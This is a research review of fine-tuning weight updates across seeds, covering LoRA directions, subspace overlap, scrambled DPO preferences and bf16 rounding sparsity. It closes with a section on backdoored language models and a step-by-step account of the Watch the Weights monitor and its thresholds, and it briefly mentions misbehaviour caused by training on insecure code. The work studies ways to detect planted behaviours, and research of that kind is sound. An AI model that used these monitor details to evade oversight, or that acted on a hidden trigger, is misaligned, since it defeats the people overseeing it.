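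They also compared adapters trained on different datasets with the same CLIP model and optimiser settings. The mean cosine similarity was only 0.014, so most of what two seeds have in common on one dataset depends on that dataset rather than on training in general.

The seed still leaves a recognisable trace. Kawamoto and colleagues tried to detect whether a mixture of several adapters included a particular one. When the mixtures without that adapter contained another run on the same model and dataset in its place, the best detector found only 52% of the mixtures that did contain the original, at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms. Without such a replacement, it perfectly separated mixtures that contained the original from those that didn't.

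### From weights to predictions

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* shows most clearly how far weights and function can diverge. It adapted Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles text, sound and video, to predict brain scans of people watching films, and compared 15 seeds (105 pairs). The updates from different seeds were nearly perpendicular to each other. They were not small, with largest singular values 0.6 to 0.8 times those of the original matrices.

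To see where the agreement arises, the study compared the changes that the adapters made at successive stages of the model:

| What was compared | Average agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0.026 |
| Change in one matrix's output, on real inputs | 0.151 |
| Change in the model's features after 1 layer | 0.355 |
| Change after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Change at layer 32, used for prediction | 0.860 |
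| Change in predicted brain responses | 0.934 |

The last value is a correlation, and the others are cosines. The weight cosine treats every input direction equally, but real inputs are concentrated in some directions, as with x in the four-input example. This can explain the rise from 0.026 to 0.151. The further rise through the layers is harder to explain. If the seeds' differences were independent noise at each layer, averaging should have raised the agreement to 0.82–0.87 by layer 8, but it was 0.43–0.54.

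The adapters were also nearly interchangeable. Pairing one seed's adapter with the output layer trained for another seed lowered the prediction score by 0.0012, from about 0.320.

A control run shows that the adapters' improvement requires brain responses matched to the correct parts of the films. An adapter trained on real responses matched to the wrong parts scored 0.187, well below the 0.291 of a model without an adapter. The control does not show how much of the agreement between seeds also depends on correct matching.

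### Is the distance between seeds a noise floor?

Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, argue that the common test of whether an effect exceeds the difference between two seeds fails for distances between LoRA weights. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters to detect flaws such as folds and pen marks in microscope images of tissue. The model learns what normal tissue looks like from a pool of clean images and flags areas it reconstructs badly. The experiments varied the software that selects tissue for this pool.

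In the study, the distance between two updates is the norm of their difference divided by the geometric mean of their norms. Adapters trained with the same seed on different pools were 0.21 to 0.39 apart, while those trained with different seeds on the same pool were 1.08 to 1.10 apart. Yet the pool had the larger effect on behaviour. Better tissue selection reduced the share of clean tissue that the model wrongly flagged from 10.3% to 1.6%, whereas a new seed changed it only from 1.6% to 1.2%. Moutselos and Maglogiannis conclude that the distance between seeds is not a valid noise floor for comparing adapters.

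They are right about adapters with the same seed. With a floor of 1.08, every change of data would count as noise, including one that removed 85% of the false alarms. The comparison is unfair because only the same-seed adapters start with the same A matrix.

The conclusion is too broad for adapters that differ in both seed and data. For these, the distance between seeds is the matched baseline, but it makes the test insensitive. The better tissue selection moved the adapters by 0.32 at a fixed seed. If this change were perpendicular to the effect of the seed, it would raise the distance from 1.09 to √(1.09² + 0.32²) ≈ 1.14. Detecting such a small increase reliably would take many runs.

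Moutselos and Maglogiannis also describe the updates from different seeds as nearly orthogonal, but their distances are too small for that. For two updates of equal length, a distance d means a cosine of 1 − d²/2. Perpendicular updates would be 1.41 apart, close to the 1.396 in the brain-response study. A distance of 1.09 implies a cosine of about 0.4, so the updates from these seeds share a substantial component.

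Even with the seed fixed, weight distance is not a good guide to behaviour. Removing images with marker ink from the pool moved the adapters by 0.26 but left the false alarms unchanged. Switching to a third tissue-selection method moved them by only 0.22 but reduced the false alarms from 1.6% to 0.9%. Removing the inked images also raised the share of out-of-focus areas that the model detected from 65.6% to 69.0%, a rise about twice the difference between two seeds. Some of the movement in the weights may therefore have had effects that the false-alarm rate does not measure.

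### Comparisons that avoid the problem

One solution is to draw A once and use it in every run. Repeating the training with the same A but a different data order would then give a suitable noise floor for adapters that share this A. It would also separate the effects of data order from those of initialisation, since a single seed usually controls both. However, sharing A raises the baseline overlap between input directions. If A hardly moves during training, the top k input directions of two adapters lie in the same r-dimensional space and overlap by k/r by chance. For k = 8 and r = 32, this is 0.25, compared with 0.003 for independent directions in 2,560 dimensions.

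Starting from the same A also matters when comparing adapters for different tasks. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trains adapters on different methods of multiplying numbers and uses the cosine between their updates as an "invariant proxy for separability". The cosine doesn't depend on how each update is factored, but it does depend on the starting values of A, so a low cosine is evidence of separate mechanisms only if the adapters began with the same A.

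If the adapters are already trained, one can compare their output directions, which A does not confine to a random subspace. This comparison works best for the strongest directions, because the random projection mixes the weaker ones.

One can also pass the same inputs x through both adapters and compare the changes ΔWx. Single matrices had a low agreement of 0.151 in the brain-response study, so it is probably better to compare whole models, or at least the features after many layers. Moutselos and Maglogiannis did this with identical images and identical added noise. On tissue with large clear spaces, better tissue selection lowered the reconstruction error by 0.039, about seven times the difference between seeds. The difference between seeds is a valid noise floor in this comparison, because perpendicular updates that have the same effect on these inputs count as the same.

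### Intruder dimensions and random low-rank updates

LoRA can also introduce prominent directions into the complete weight matrix, W + ΔW. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular directions of language models' weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. It defined an intruder dimension as one of the fine-tuned matrix's strongest output directions whose cosine with every output direction of the pretrained matrix is below a chosen threshold.

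In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared among the top ten directions per matrix after LoRA training at ranks up to at least 256. Almost none appeared after full fine-tuning, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, or after training a rank-2,048 adapter on mathematics.

The pretrained output directions span the entire output space, so an intruder is a mixture of many of them, as a random direction is. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of many LLaMA2-7B matrices, the largest cosine between a random direction and 4,096 mutually perpendicular ones is typically about √(2 ln 4096 / 4096) ≈ 0.06. A random direction would therefore count as an intruder at almost any threshold if it were strong enough to reach the top ten. This roughly requires a strength above the tenth-largest singular value of the pretrained matrix.

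A low-rank update can reach that strength with a smaller norm. If an update has Frobenius norm F, spread evenly over 16 directions, each direction has a singular value of F/4. A full 4,096×4,096 matrix of noise with the same norm has a top singular value of only F/32. A random rank-16 update can therefore create intruders at a norm where full-rank noise does not. The effect should weaken as the rank rises, as Shuttleworth and colleagues found.

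Some of their other results also fit this explanation. They report that adding orthogonal vectors to the pretrained weights models the appearance of intruders well, and that the LoRA initialisation seed has no effect on the resulting structure. Intruders therefore appear with every seed, though their directions may differ. But training only B, with A frozen at its random values, produced fewer intruders. Random input directions are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, although training only B may also have made the updates smaller.

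The best baseline would keep the real update's singular values and replace its directions with random ones. Since strong random directions nearly always count as intruders, a real update could hardly produce many more than this baseline. Finding fewer would be more informative, because it would suggest that training had strengthened directions already in the pretrained matrix.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also reduced the intruders' singular values, which made the model much better at predicting text like its pretraining data and only slightly worse at the new task. Reducing the singular values of other directions did not have the same benefit, so the intruders cause some of the forgetting that follows fine-tuning. But showing that intruders carry learned content would require the same test on random directions of the same strength, because those might also damage the model's earlier abilities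 while contributing little to the task.

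## Repeated full fine-tuning and a control with scrambled preferences

Full fine-tuning lacks LoRA's randomly initialised matrix A, which makes input directions differ between seeds, so the top singular directions should recur across seeds more easily than in LoRA. But two updates can be almost identical and still have completely different top directions, so comparing only those directions can make similar updates look unrelated.

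### Why single directions can rotate

Suppose an update has singular values 1.00, 0.98 and 0.40, and a second run produces the same update plus a perturbation E whose largest singular value is at most 0.05. If E lowers the first singular value by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, the first two directions swap order, so the top directions of the two runs are perpendicular even though the updates barely differ. Other perturbations of at most 0.02 can rotate the top direction to any angle in the plane of the first two.

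The plane itself is much steadier. Per-Åke Wedin proved a limit on its movement in 1972, which *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) states in this form:

sin Θ ≤ max(‖EV̂‖, ‖ÛᵀE‖) / δ, with δ = σ̂ₖ − σₖ₊₁ > 0

Here Θ is the largest principal angle between the top k directions before and after the perturbation, on either the input or the output side. V̂ and Û hold the perturbed input and output directions, σ̂ₖ is the last singular value kept from the perturbed matrix, and σₖ₊₁ is the first one left out of the original. The subspace therefore turns by at most the size of the perturbation divided by the gap between the singular values kept and those left out.

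In the example, the perturbation can move each singular value by at most 0.05. For k = 2, σ̂₂ is therefore at least 0.93, and the gap δ is at least 0.93 − 0.40 = 0.53. So sin Θ is at most 0.05/0.53 ≈ 0.094, and the plane turns by at most 5.4°. This bound is nearly tight, since a perturbation that mixes the second and third directions with strength 0.05 turns the plane by 4.9°.

The theorem gives no such guarantee for k = 1. The version in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) requires the perturbation to be smaller than the gap in the original matrix, and the gap between 1.00 and 0.98 is only 0.02. The overlap between the two runs could therefore be 0 for the top direction and still be at least 0.99 for the top two.

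*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares gradients in this steadier way, by the average principal angle between their top k input directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features rarely reappeared with another seed, but the subspace they spanned did.

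Choosing a larger k doesn't solve the problem if the cut falls between two nearly equal singular values. Fine-tuning updates have a long tail of slowly falling singular values, so there is probably no clear gap after the sixteenth direction, and directions near the cut can move in and out of the top k.

Wedin's bound also assumes the worst possible perturbation. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) points out that the bound becomes loose or even uninformative when the gap is not comparable to the noise. For example, a planted direction of strength 2 in noise whose top singular value is also 2 fails the condition in *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, but random noise rotates it by only about 30°. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for directions to recur, but not necessary.

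### Overlap between seeds and between kinds of data

Altaf measured recurrence in the full fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. Recurrence here is the subspace overlap between the top 16 output directions of two updates to the same weight matrix. The table gives averages over all attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
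| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and shuffled words | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Instructions and shuffled words | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Instructions and random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Strong directions recur only partly in full fine-tuning. An overlap of 0.32 could mean that five of the sixteen directions recur exactly and the others not at all, or that all sixteen recur imperfectly. As with a planted direction in noise, two noisy runs overlap less with each other than each does with the subspace they share. If the runs' errors are independent, overlaps of 0.32 and 0.51 between runs correspond to overlaps of about 0.57 and 0.71 between a single run and the shared subspace.

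The repeated runs also used a new sample of the data, so the overlaps were probably lower than if only the seed had changed. But the new sample makes the result more general, because directions that depend on particular examples could not have raised the overlap.

The data seems to matter less in Qwen than in SmolLM2. In Qwen, after subtracting the random value, updates from different kinds of data share about two thirds as much as repeated runs do, compared with only about a quarter as much in SmolLM2. Most of the recurrence in Qwen would therefore have appeared with quite different text. Weight decay cannot be the reason, because Altaf did not use it in these fine-tunes, but drift caused by the Adam optimiser could contribute.

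In SmolLM2, the Wikipedia update overlaps more with the update from the same articles in scrambled word order (0.18) than with the code update (0.12). Some of the shared directions therefore seem to depend on which words occur and not on their order. In Qwen, the corresponding values, 0.21 and 0.20, are too close to show this.

Input directions gave the same ordering, with smaller overlaps between different kinds of data. Without LoRA's random A matrix, both the input and output directions of the update can therefore recur across runs. Nikolich and colleagues found a cosine of 0.99 between the top output directions of two LoRA seeds, but they compared one direction instead of sixteen, in a different model. Their result therefore doesn't establish that LoRA's output directions are more stable than those of full fine-tuning.

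Averaging over matrices also hides how the overlap expected by chance varies with a matrix's shape. In Qwen, an overlap of 0.13 would be at chance level for a value matrix but about 40 times chance level for a feed-forward gate matrix with 4,864 output dimensions. Separate values for each matrix type are needed to tell which recur best.

### Fifty runs that differ only in seed

A larger experiment with an image model separates the part of an update that is common to all seeds from the part that changes with the seed. Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, fine-tuned CLIP 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed, which controlled the order of the images and the random changes made to them. Within each layer, the updates had nearly the same length, and the angle between any two was nearly the same.

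They then averaged some of the models and measured the distance to the average of all 50. If the seed-specific parts of the updates are perpendicular to one another and have equal length s, the distance for an average of N models should be s√(1/N − 1/50). The distance for a single model gives s ≈ 13.27, and this value predicts the others:

| Models averaged | Measured distance | Predicted distance | ImageNet accuracy |
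|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | (used to find s) | 79.72% |
| 2 | 9.19 | 9.19 | 80.24% |
| 3 | 7.44 | 7.43 | 80.35% |
| 5 | 5.63 | 5.63 | 80.47% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 80.59% |

The very close agreement supports treating an update to these models as a common part plus independent noise, which was only an assumption in the earlier estimates for other fine-tuned image classifiers. The 100 BERT models, by contrast, split into two groups. The results may differ because Jang and colleagues' CLIP classifiers did not start from random weights.

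The seed-specific part seems to contribute nothing useful. Averaging 50 models removes 98% of its energy, and accuracy rises by almost a point on ImageNet and by 2.5 points on images from other sources. Jang and colleagues also added random noise to the average, matching the spread of the fine-tuned models in each layer, and the resulting models performed about as well as fine-tuned ones. For this task, the seed-specific part therefore behaves like random noise of the same size. The useful changes are in the common part, though it may also include movement unrelated to the images.

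The angle between two seeds shrank steadily during training. In a simple model that explains this, every step adds the same common movement plus independent noise, so the common part grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. A cosine of 0.20 between two seeds after one epoch would then rise to 0.50 after four. Real gradients change during training, so the model is only a rough guide.

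Training length may therefore explain some of the differences between datasets in Altaf's experiment. The code runs took fewer than half as many steps as the others and overlapped least across seeds. A longer code run overlapped with the original one by 0.37 in Qwen and 0.54 in SmolLM2, compared with 0.26 and 0.34 for two short code runs. But the longer run may have included some of the same files as the original, which would also raise the overlap.

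### Which parts of a model are most stable

There is little evidence on layers. In Jang and colleagues' image models, biases and the final classifier agreed better between seeds than attention and feed-forward weights did. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that, across repeated training runs of GPT-like models, attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable, while the residual stream was much more stable than the heads. Weight decay made the heads more consistent. These GPT-like models were trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned from one base, so their differences include effects that a common starting point would remove. Neither study compares the singular directions of updates.

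Other studies repeat full fine-tuning but measure something else. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* compared the models' predictions, not their weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared which individual weights changed. Of the weights that changed with one seed, 60.5% also changed with another, against 36.7% expected by chance. Different runs therefore tend to change the same weights, but they could change them in opposite directions, and which weights count as changed also depends on rounding.

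*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) comes closer to testing a direction. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code, which can cause misbehaviour well beyond programming, and used a projection to summarise the change as one number. The projection was positive for LoRA at every rank tested but negative for full fine-tuning with all four seeds. Four random signs would all match one time in eight, but the average of −0.073 ± 0.022 is also well away from zero. An attempt to reconstruct the misbehaviour from a low-rank part of the full update was inconclusive. A projection chosen in advance can therefore give a repeatable result even when it is unclear whether the update's strongest directions produce the misbehaviour.

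### Real and scrambled preference labels

Recurrence alone cannot show that a direction carries what the data was meant to teach. Altaf tested this with DPO (direct preference optimisation). For each pair of a better and a worse answer, the loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(−βm))

where m is the increase in the log probability of the better answer since the start of training, minus the increase for the worse answer. The constant β was 0.1. When the model raises the better answer relative to the worse one, m grows and the loss falls.

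Training started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model and used 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by AI. A control run used the same prompts and answers but swapped the labels in a random half of the pairs, so there was no consistent preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the model trained on real labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and a second run with another seed and data sample did so 74% of the time. The control scored 51%, about chance. With so few held-out pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points.

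The updates hardly reflected this difference. The top 16 output directions of the first real-label update overlapped by 0.27 with those of the control and by 0.28 with those of the second real-label run. All three updates had the same length to two decimal places and nearly the same concentration of energy.

Altaf concludes that, at this strength of preference learning, almost none of the update's shape or direction comes from learning the preferences. The top directions may mostly reflect the base model and the training process. The substantial overlap between different kinds of data in Qwen supports this interpretation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also supports it, reporting that reinforcement learning from one pretrained model makes its visible changes in much the same regions across runs, datasets and algorithms. But that finding concerns where changes occur, and the SmolLM2 results show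 that data can also strongly influence their direction.

The measure may also be too coarse, particularly because subspace overlap ignores signs. At the start of training, m is zero for every pair, so swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient. A run with every label reversed would therefore begin with the update −ΔW instead of ΔW. These two updates have identical singular subspaces, so their overlap is 1, even though they push the model towards opposite preferences. The cosine between the complete updates would be −1.

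When half of the labels are swapped at random, the initial updates from the original and scrambled labels have an expected cosine of zero, because the swapped pairs cancel the rest. Their top subspaces can still agree, because both updates combine gradients from the same texts, and these gradients tend to lie along the same input and output directions. Comparing the original run's signed cosine with the control to its signed cosine with a second seed would test for a learned preference much more directly than subspace overlap does.

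An average over the whole model could also miss a local effect. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, so if scrambling the labels reduced the overlap from 0.28 to the random value of 0.04 in one layer and had no effect elsewhere, the average would fall by 0.01, the difference Altaf found. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives some reason to expect uneven effects. It compared models trained on clean and corrupted data and found that flipped labels distorted their internal representations more than other kinds of noise did, generally most in the later layers. But it used ordinary task labels rather than preferences, and representations can change more visibly than weights.

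Preference learning may have been too weak to dominate the update. A model that never changed would have a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 on every pair, and the two real-label runs averaged 0.69 and 0.70 over training. Both runs ranked more pairs correctly than incorrectly, but large mistakes offset the improvement in loss. The control could not predict its random labels and averaged 0.83, so it had also changed the answers' probabilities considerably. Stronger preference training might separate the updates more clearly, but Altaf ran the experiment only on this one small model.

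The comparison also mixes the effects of texts and labels. The control shares all its texts and half its labels with the first real-label run, while the second real-label run uses different texts. Shared texts probably raise the overlap with the control, and scrambled labels may lower it. These effects could offset each other and leave the overlaps nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.28, even if the preferences did influence the directions. A cleaner test would repeat the real-label training on the same pairs with a new seed, then compare it with a scrambled run that uses the same pairs and seed.

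The preferences must have affected the weights, because the models started from the same point and ended with different accuracy on held-out pairs. The experiment gives no evidence that this effect lies in the top 16 output directions. The two real-label runs had an overlap of 0.28, seven times the random value, but a model that had learned no preferences produced almost the same overlap, so the overlap alone is not evidence of learned preferences.

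## Reinforcement-learning updates that look sparse: the effect of rounding

One can also compare runs by which individual weights changed, instead of by their singular directions. After reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, most stored weights often have exactly the same values as before, and different runs tend to change the same ones. Rounding can produce much of this pattern, even though it looks as if a small, recurring set of weights does all the learning.

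### How bf16 stores a weight

A bf16 number consists of a sign, a power of two and eight significant bits, so there are only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.1 lies between 1/16 and 1/8, where neighbouring values are 1/2048, or about 0.00049, apart. The nearest value to 0.1 is 205/2048 ≈ 0.10010.

Suppose a training step adds 0.000003 to this weight, a plausible amount at the learning rates common in RL. The result rounds back to 205/2048, because reaching the next value takes an update of more than half a gap, about 0.00024, and this one is about 80 times too small. The same update does change a weight of 0.0005, where the gap is only 0.0000038. Rounding moves that weight by one full gap, slightly more than intended. In general, the smallest update that changes a weight is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size.

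### Rounding during training and rounding at the end

If the optimiser keeps only the bf16 weights, every step starts again from the rounded value, so a thousand updates of 0.000003 leave the weight at 0.10010. Many training programs therefore keep a second copy in fp32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits. In this copy the updates add up to 0.003, and the bf16 version moves by six gaps.

Rounding only when the checkpoint is saved is less harmful, but it can still hide changes. If the thousand updates had random signs, their sum would typically be about 0.0001, less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values. The saved bf16 weight would then look unchanged even though the fp32 copy had changed at every step.

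Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured how rounding during training affects models that control robots. Without a full fp32 copy of the weights, rounding erased at least 79% of updates to bf16 weights at every check. For the model π0.5, trained at a tenth of its default learning rate, success on simulated object-handling tasks was 5.1% without the copy and 80.9% with it. At the default rate, the figures were 89.0% and 97.7%. The training loss fell in every case, so it was of little use for detecting the problem.

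Altaf had the same problem in a first round of fine-tuning, where 77–98% of the weights never changed. In the later runs, including those with scrambled preferences, Altaf kept the weights in fp32, and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed unchanged.

RL software usually keeps an fp32 copy of the weights but computes with a bf16 copy. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, followed five language models with up to 7 billion parameters through this kind of training. At each step, about 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients, yet about 99% of the bf16 values did not change.

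*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same contrast in a 30-billion-parameter model. More than 99.4% of its fp32 weights changed from one synchronisation to the next, but fewer than 1% of its bf16 weights did. In fp16, which has 11 significant bits, 2.4% changed. Rounding removes most updates because they are much smaller than the weights. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1, while most single updates are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001.

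### Unchanged weights in released models

A released checkpoint shows only the total change over a whole run. Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after RL or preference training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by at most 0.00001. They also repeated the count with smaller tolerances:

| Algorithm | Model | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
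|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| SimPO | Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0% | 75.3% |

The larger tolerance hides real changes to small weights. Near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. But even with the strict tolerance, more than half of the weights in each of these models were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6–15% unchanged.

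The updates had 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank, but rank barely distinguishes an update from noise. A sparse matrix can easily have full rank. For example, a 1,000×1,000 diagonal matrix can have rank 1,000 with only 0.1% of its entries nonzero.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated DPO and PRIME training while updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Average accuracy was slightly higher than with full training, at 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME. These tasks therefore did not require the changes that rounding had hidden in the other weights.

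With DPO, 94.0% of the final weights also matched those from full training to within 0.00001, as did 90.5% with PRIME. These figures are less striking because 81.4% of the weights in the released DPO model and 77.0% in the released PRIME model are that close to their values before training.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made almost no difference to the sparsity. The data's effect is compatible with rounding if updates from familiar text are small and mostly cancel, while those from unfamiliar text add up.

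However, the general comparison between RL and SFT does not control for the learning rate. RL typically uses lower rates than SFT, and in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, RL became unstable at rates above about 0.000005.

### Why independent runs change the same weights

Besides changing the seed, Mukherjee and colleagues compared runs with different training data and algorithms. For the overlap between two runs, their chance value is the share of all weights that changed in the second run. The last column below treats each weight as 1 if it changed and 0 if it did not, and gives the correlation between runs implied by their figures:

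| What differed | Weights changed in run 1 that also changed in run 2 | Expected by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 0.38 |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 0.26 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 0.33 |

The last comparison used a different base model, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the agreement persisted when everything about the training changed, which suggests that much of it comes from the base model.

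The chance value assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, but rounding makes small weights much more likely to change than large ones. Suppose half the weights are small and half are large, and each run changes 66% of the small ones and 7% of the large ones, independently of the other run. Overall, 36.5% of the weights change, so the chance value is 36.5%. Yet the expected overlap is

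(0.66² + 0.07²) / (0.66 + 0.07) ≈ 0.60

which is almost exactly the overlap between the two seeds, even though the updates in this example have nothing in common.

A more realistic calculation assumes that the weights and updates are normally distributed, that the updates are independent of the weights and of each other, and that a weight changes when its update exceeds a fixed fraction of the weight's size. If 36.7% of the weights change in each run, the expected overlap is about 63%, slightly more than the measured 60.5%. This estimate is crude, since updates of more equal size would raise the overlap and the tolerance of 0.00001 would lower it somewhat. But it shows that rounding alone can produce as much agreement as there was between the seeds.

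A better null baseline would add independent random updates of the right size to the base model, round the results to bf16 and measure how often the same weights change. Only overlap above that level would be evidence that the training runs favour the same weights.

### Does the pretrained model steer the changes?

*The Path Not Taken* explains the sparsity as a side effect of how RL changes the weights. In its account, each RL step changes the model's outputs only a little, and the structure of the pretrained weights steers the step away from their strongest singular directions. Rounding to bf16 then hides the smallest changes, which makes the update look sparse.

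The study counted weights as unchanged only if their bf16 values matched exactly. RL left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. Raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear. This fits the rounding explanation well, because a higher learning rate would not change weights that received no gradient.

Three further experiments tested the steering. The first compared five models trained from one base model with different datasets and RL algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both. The overlap expected by chance was 43%, but the calculation with normally distributed weights gives about 55%, so rounding could account for most of the difference. The changes also formed stripes along rows or columns of the matrices. The stripes are better evidence of steering, although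 rows of unusually small weights could also produce them.

The second experiment measured changes to "principal weights", the positions with the largest entries when only the strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix are kept. RL changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. Since principal weights tend to be large, rounding would produce both results. Excluding small principal weights further reduced the overlap between principal and changed weights, but it also left only larger weights. A fair test would compare principal weights with other weights of the same size.

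Training only the half of the weights with the highest principal scores gave an average of 53.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for the other half and 57.4% for all weights. This is evidence about learning rather than stored changes, but rounding may affect it, because larger weights have to accumulate more movement before the model computes with a new bf16 value.

In the third experiment, *The Path Not Taken* used parameter symmetries to alter the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base before training without changing the model's function. It rotated the value and output matrices in two layers and reordered the attention heads in one of those layers. After training, the positions of the weight changes in the two layers matched those from an ordinary run only at chance level, while agreement in the other layers remained high. The paper calls this strong causal evidence that the pretrained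 geometry steers the changes.

The result shows that the pattern depends on the pretrained weights, but it doesn't separate the effect of steering from that of rounding. Reordering heads moves each weight to another position, so comparing the original positions would give low agreement even if training changed the same weights. Rotation mixes large and small weights, which gives each position a new rounding threshold.

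*The Path Not Taken* argues that precision alone can't explain the sparsity because the software keeps the optimiser's values in fp32. Small updates do accumulate in that case, but a weight still looks unchanged in a bf16 checkpoint if its total change is less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values. These thresholds are the same for all runs from one base model.

Both papers find that RL leaves far more stored weights unchanged than SFT does, and that the changed positions partly recur across runs. They disagree about whether the unchanged weights receive updates. Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70% of the weights in the PRIME model as untouched throughout training, while *The Path Not Taken* holds that such weights receive updates too small to change their stored bf16 values. The dense gradients that Miahi and Belilovsky measured support the second view. Miahi and Belilovsky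 also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in fp32 removes the sparsity.

### The rounding floor

Rounding affects singular directions as well as individual weights. Altaf estimated this effect by simulating a random rounding error of up to half a gap for every weight, independently before and after training. The largest singular value of the resulting error matrix is the rounding floor. Rounding of this size cannot by itself create a direction with a larger singular value, so any direction above the floor must contain some real change.

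In ten of the twelve released model pairs for which Altaf computed the floor, at least 78% of the update's singular values were above it. The exceptions were two late stages in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a language model with public training data:

| Training stage | Singular values above the floor | Weights with identical bf16 values |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13% | 39% |
| RL | 3% | 52% |

These updates were less than half a percent of the size of the weights, and two independent roundings alone would produce a difference of roughly 0.2%, so rounding could explain much of the long tail of weak directions. However, the simulation overestimates the error for weights that barely move, because they round to the same value before and after training and the two errors cancel. A direction below the floor may therefore still be real.

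The floor matters much less for the strongest directions. Both updates have a stable rank of only about 1% of the maximum because a few directions are much stronger than the rest, and rounding is unlikely to have produced them.

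## Reading planted behaviours from the top singular directions

Rounding is unlikely to explain the strongest singular directions of an update, but these directions could still be unrelated to the content of the training data. A direct test is to plant a known behaviour in a model and see whether the top directions reveal it. Most such tests use backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic".

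There is some reason to expect a backdoor to produce a strong singular direction. Training builds a layer's weight update from products δxᵀ, where δ is an error signal and x is the layer's input. If training repeated a single input x, the error signals could differ, but the products would still sum to one vector times xᵀ, so the update would have only one singular direction. A dataset with a backdoor is a milder case. The trigger appears in many examples, always paired with the same behaviour, so its contributions add up, while those from more varied text partly cancel.

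### How Watch the Weights works

Watch the Weights (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses output directions to monitor a model while people use it. It requires the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, but not the training data or the trigger.

1. In each layer, compute ΔW for the two matrices that write to the residual stream: the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the feed-forward layer.
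2. Keep the top 20 output directions of each update. These lie in the residual stream, so they can be compared with the model's activations there.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. At every token, compute the cosine between the activation after the layer and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values for each direction.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token's cosine falls more than 0.01 outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

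Suppose one direction's cosines lie between −0.08 and 0.11 in ordinary conversations. A prompt that reaches 0.115, just above that range, still passes, but one that reaches 0.35 is flagged. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens. They also skip the last three layers, which leaves 29 × 2 × 20 = 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B.

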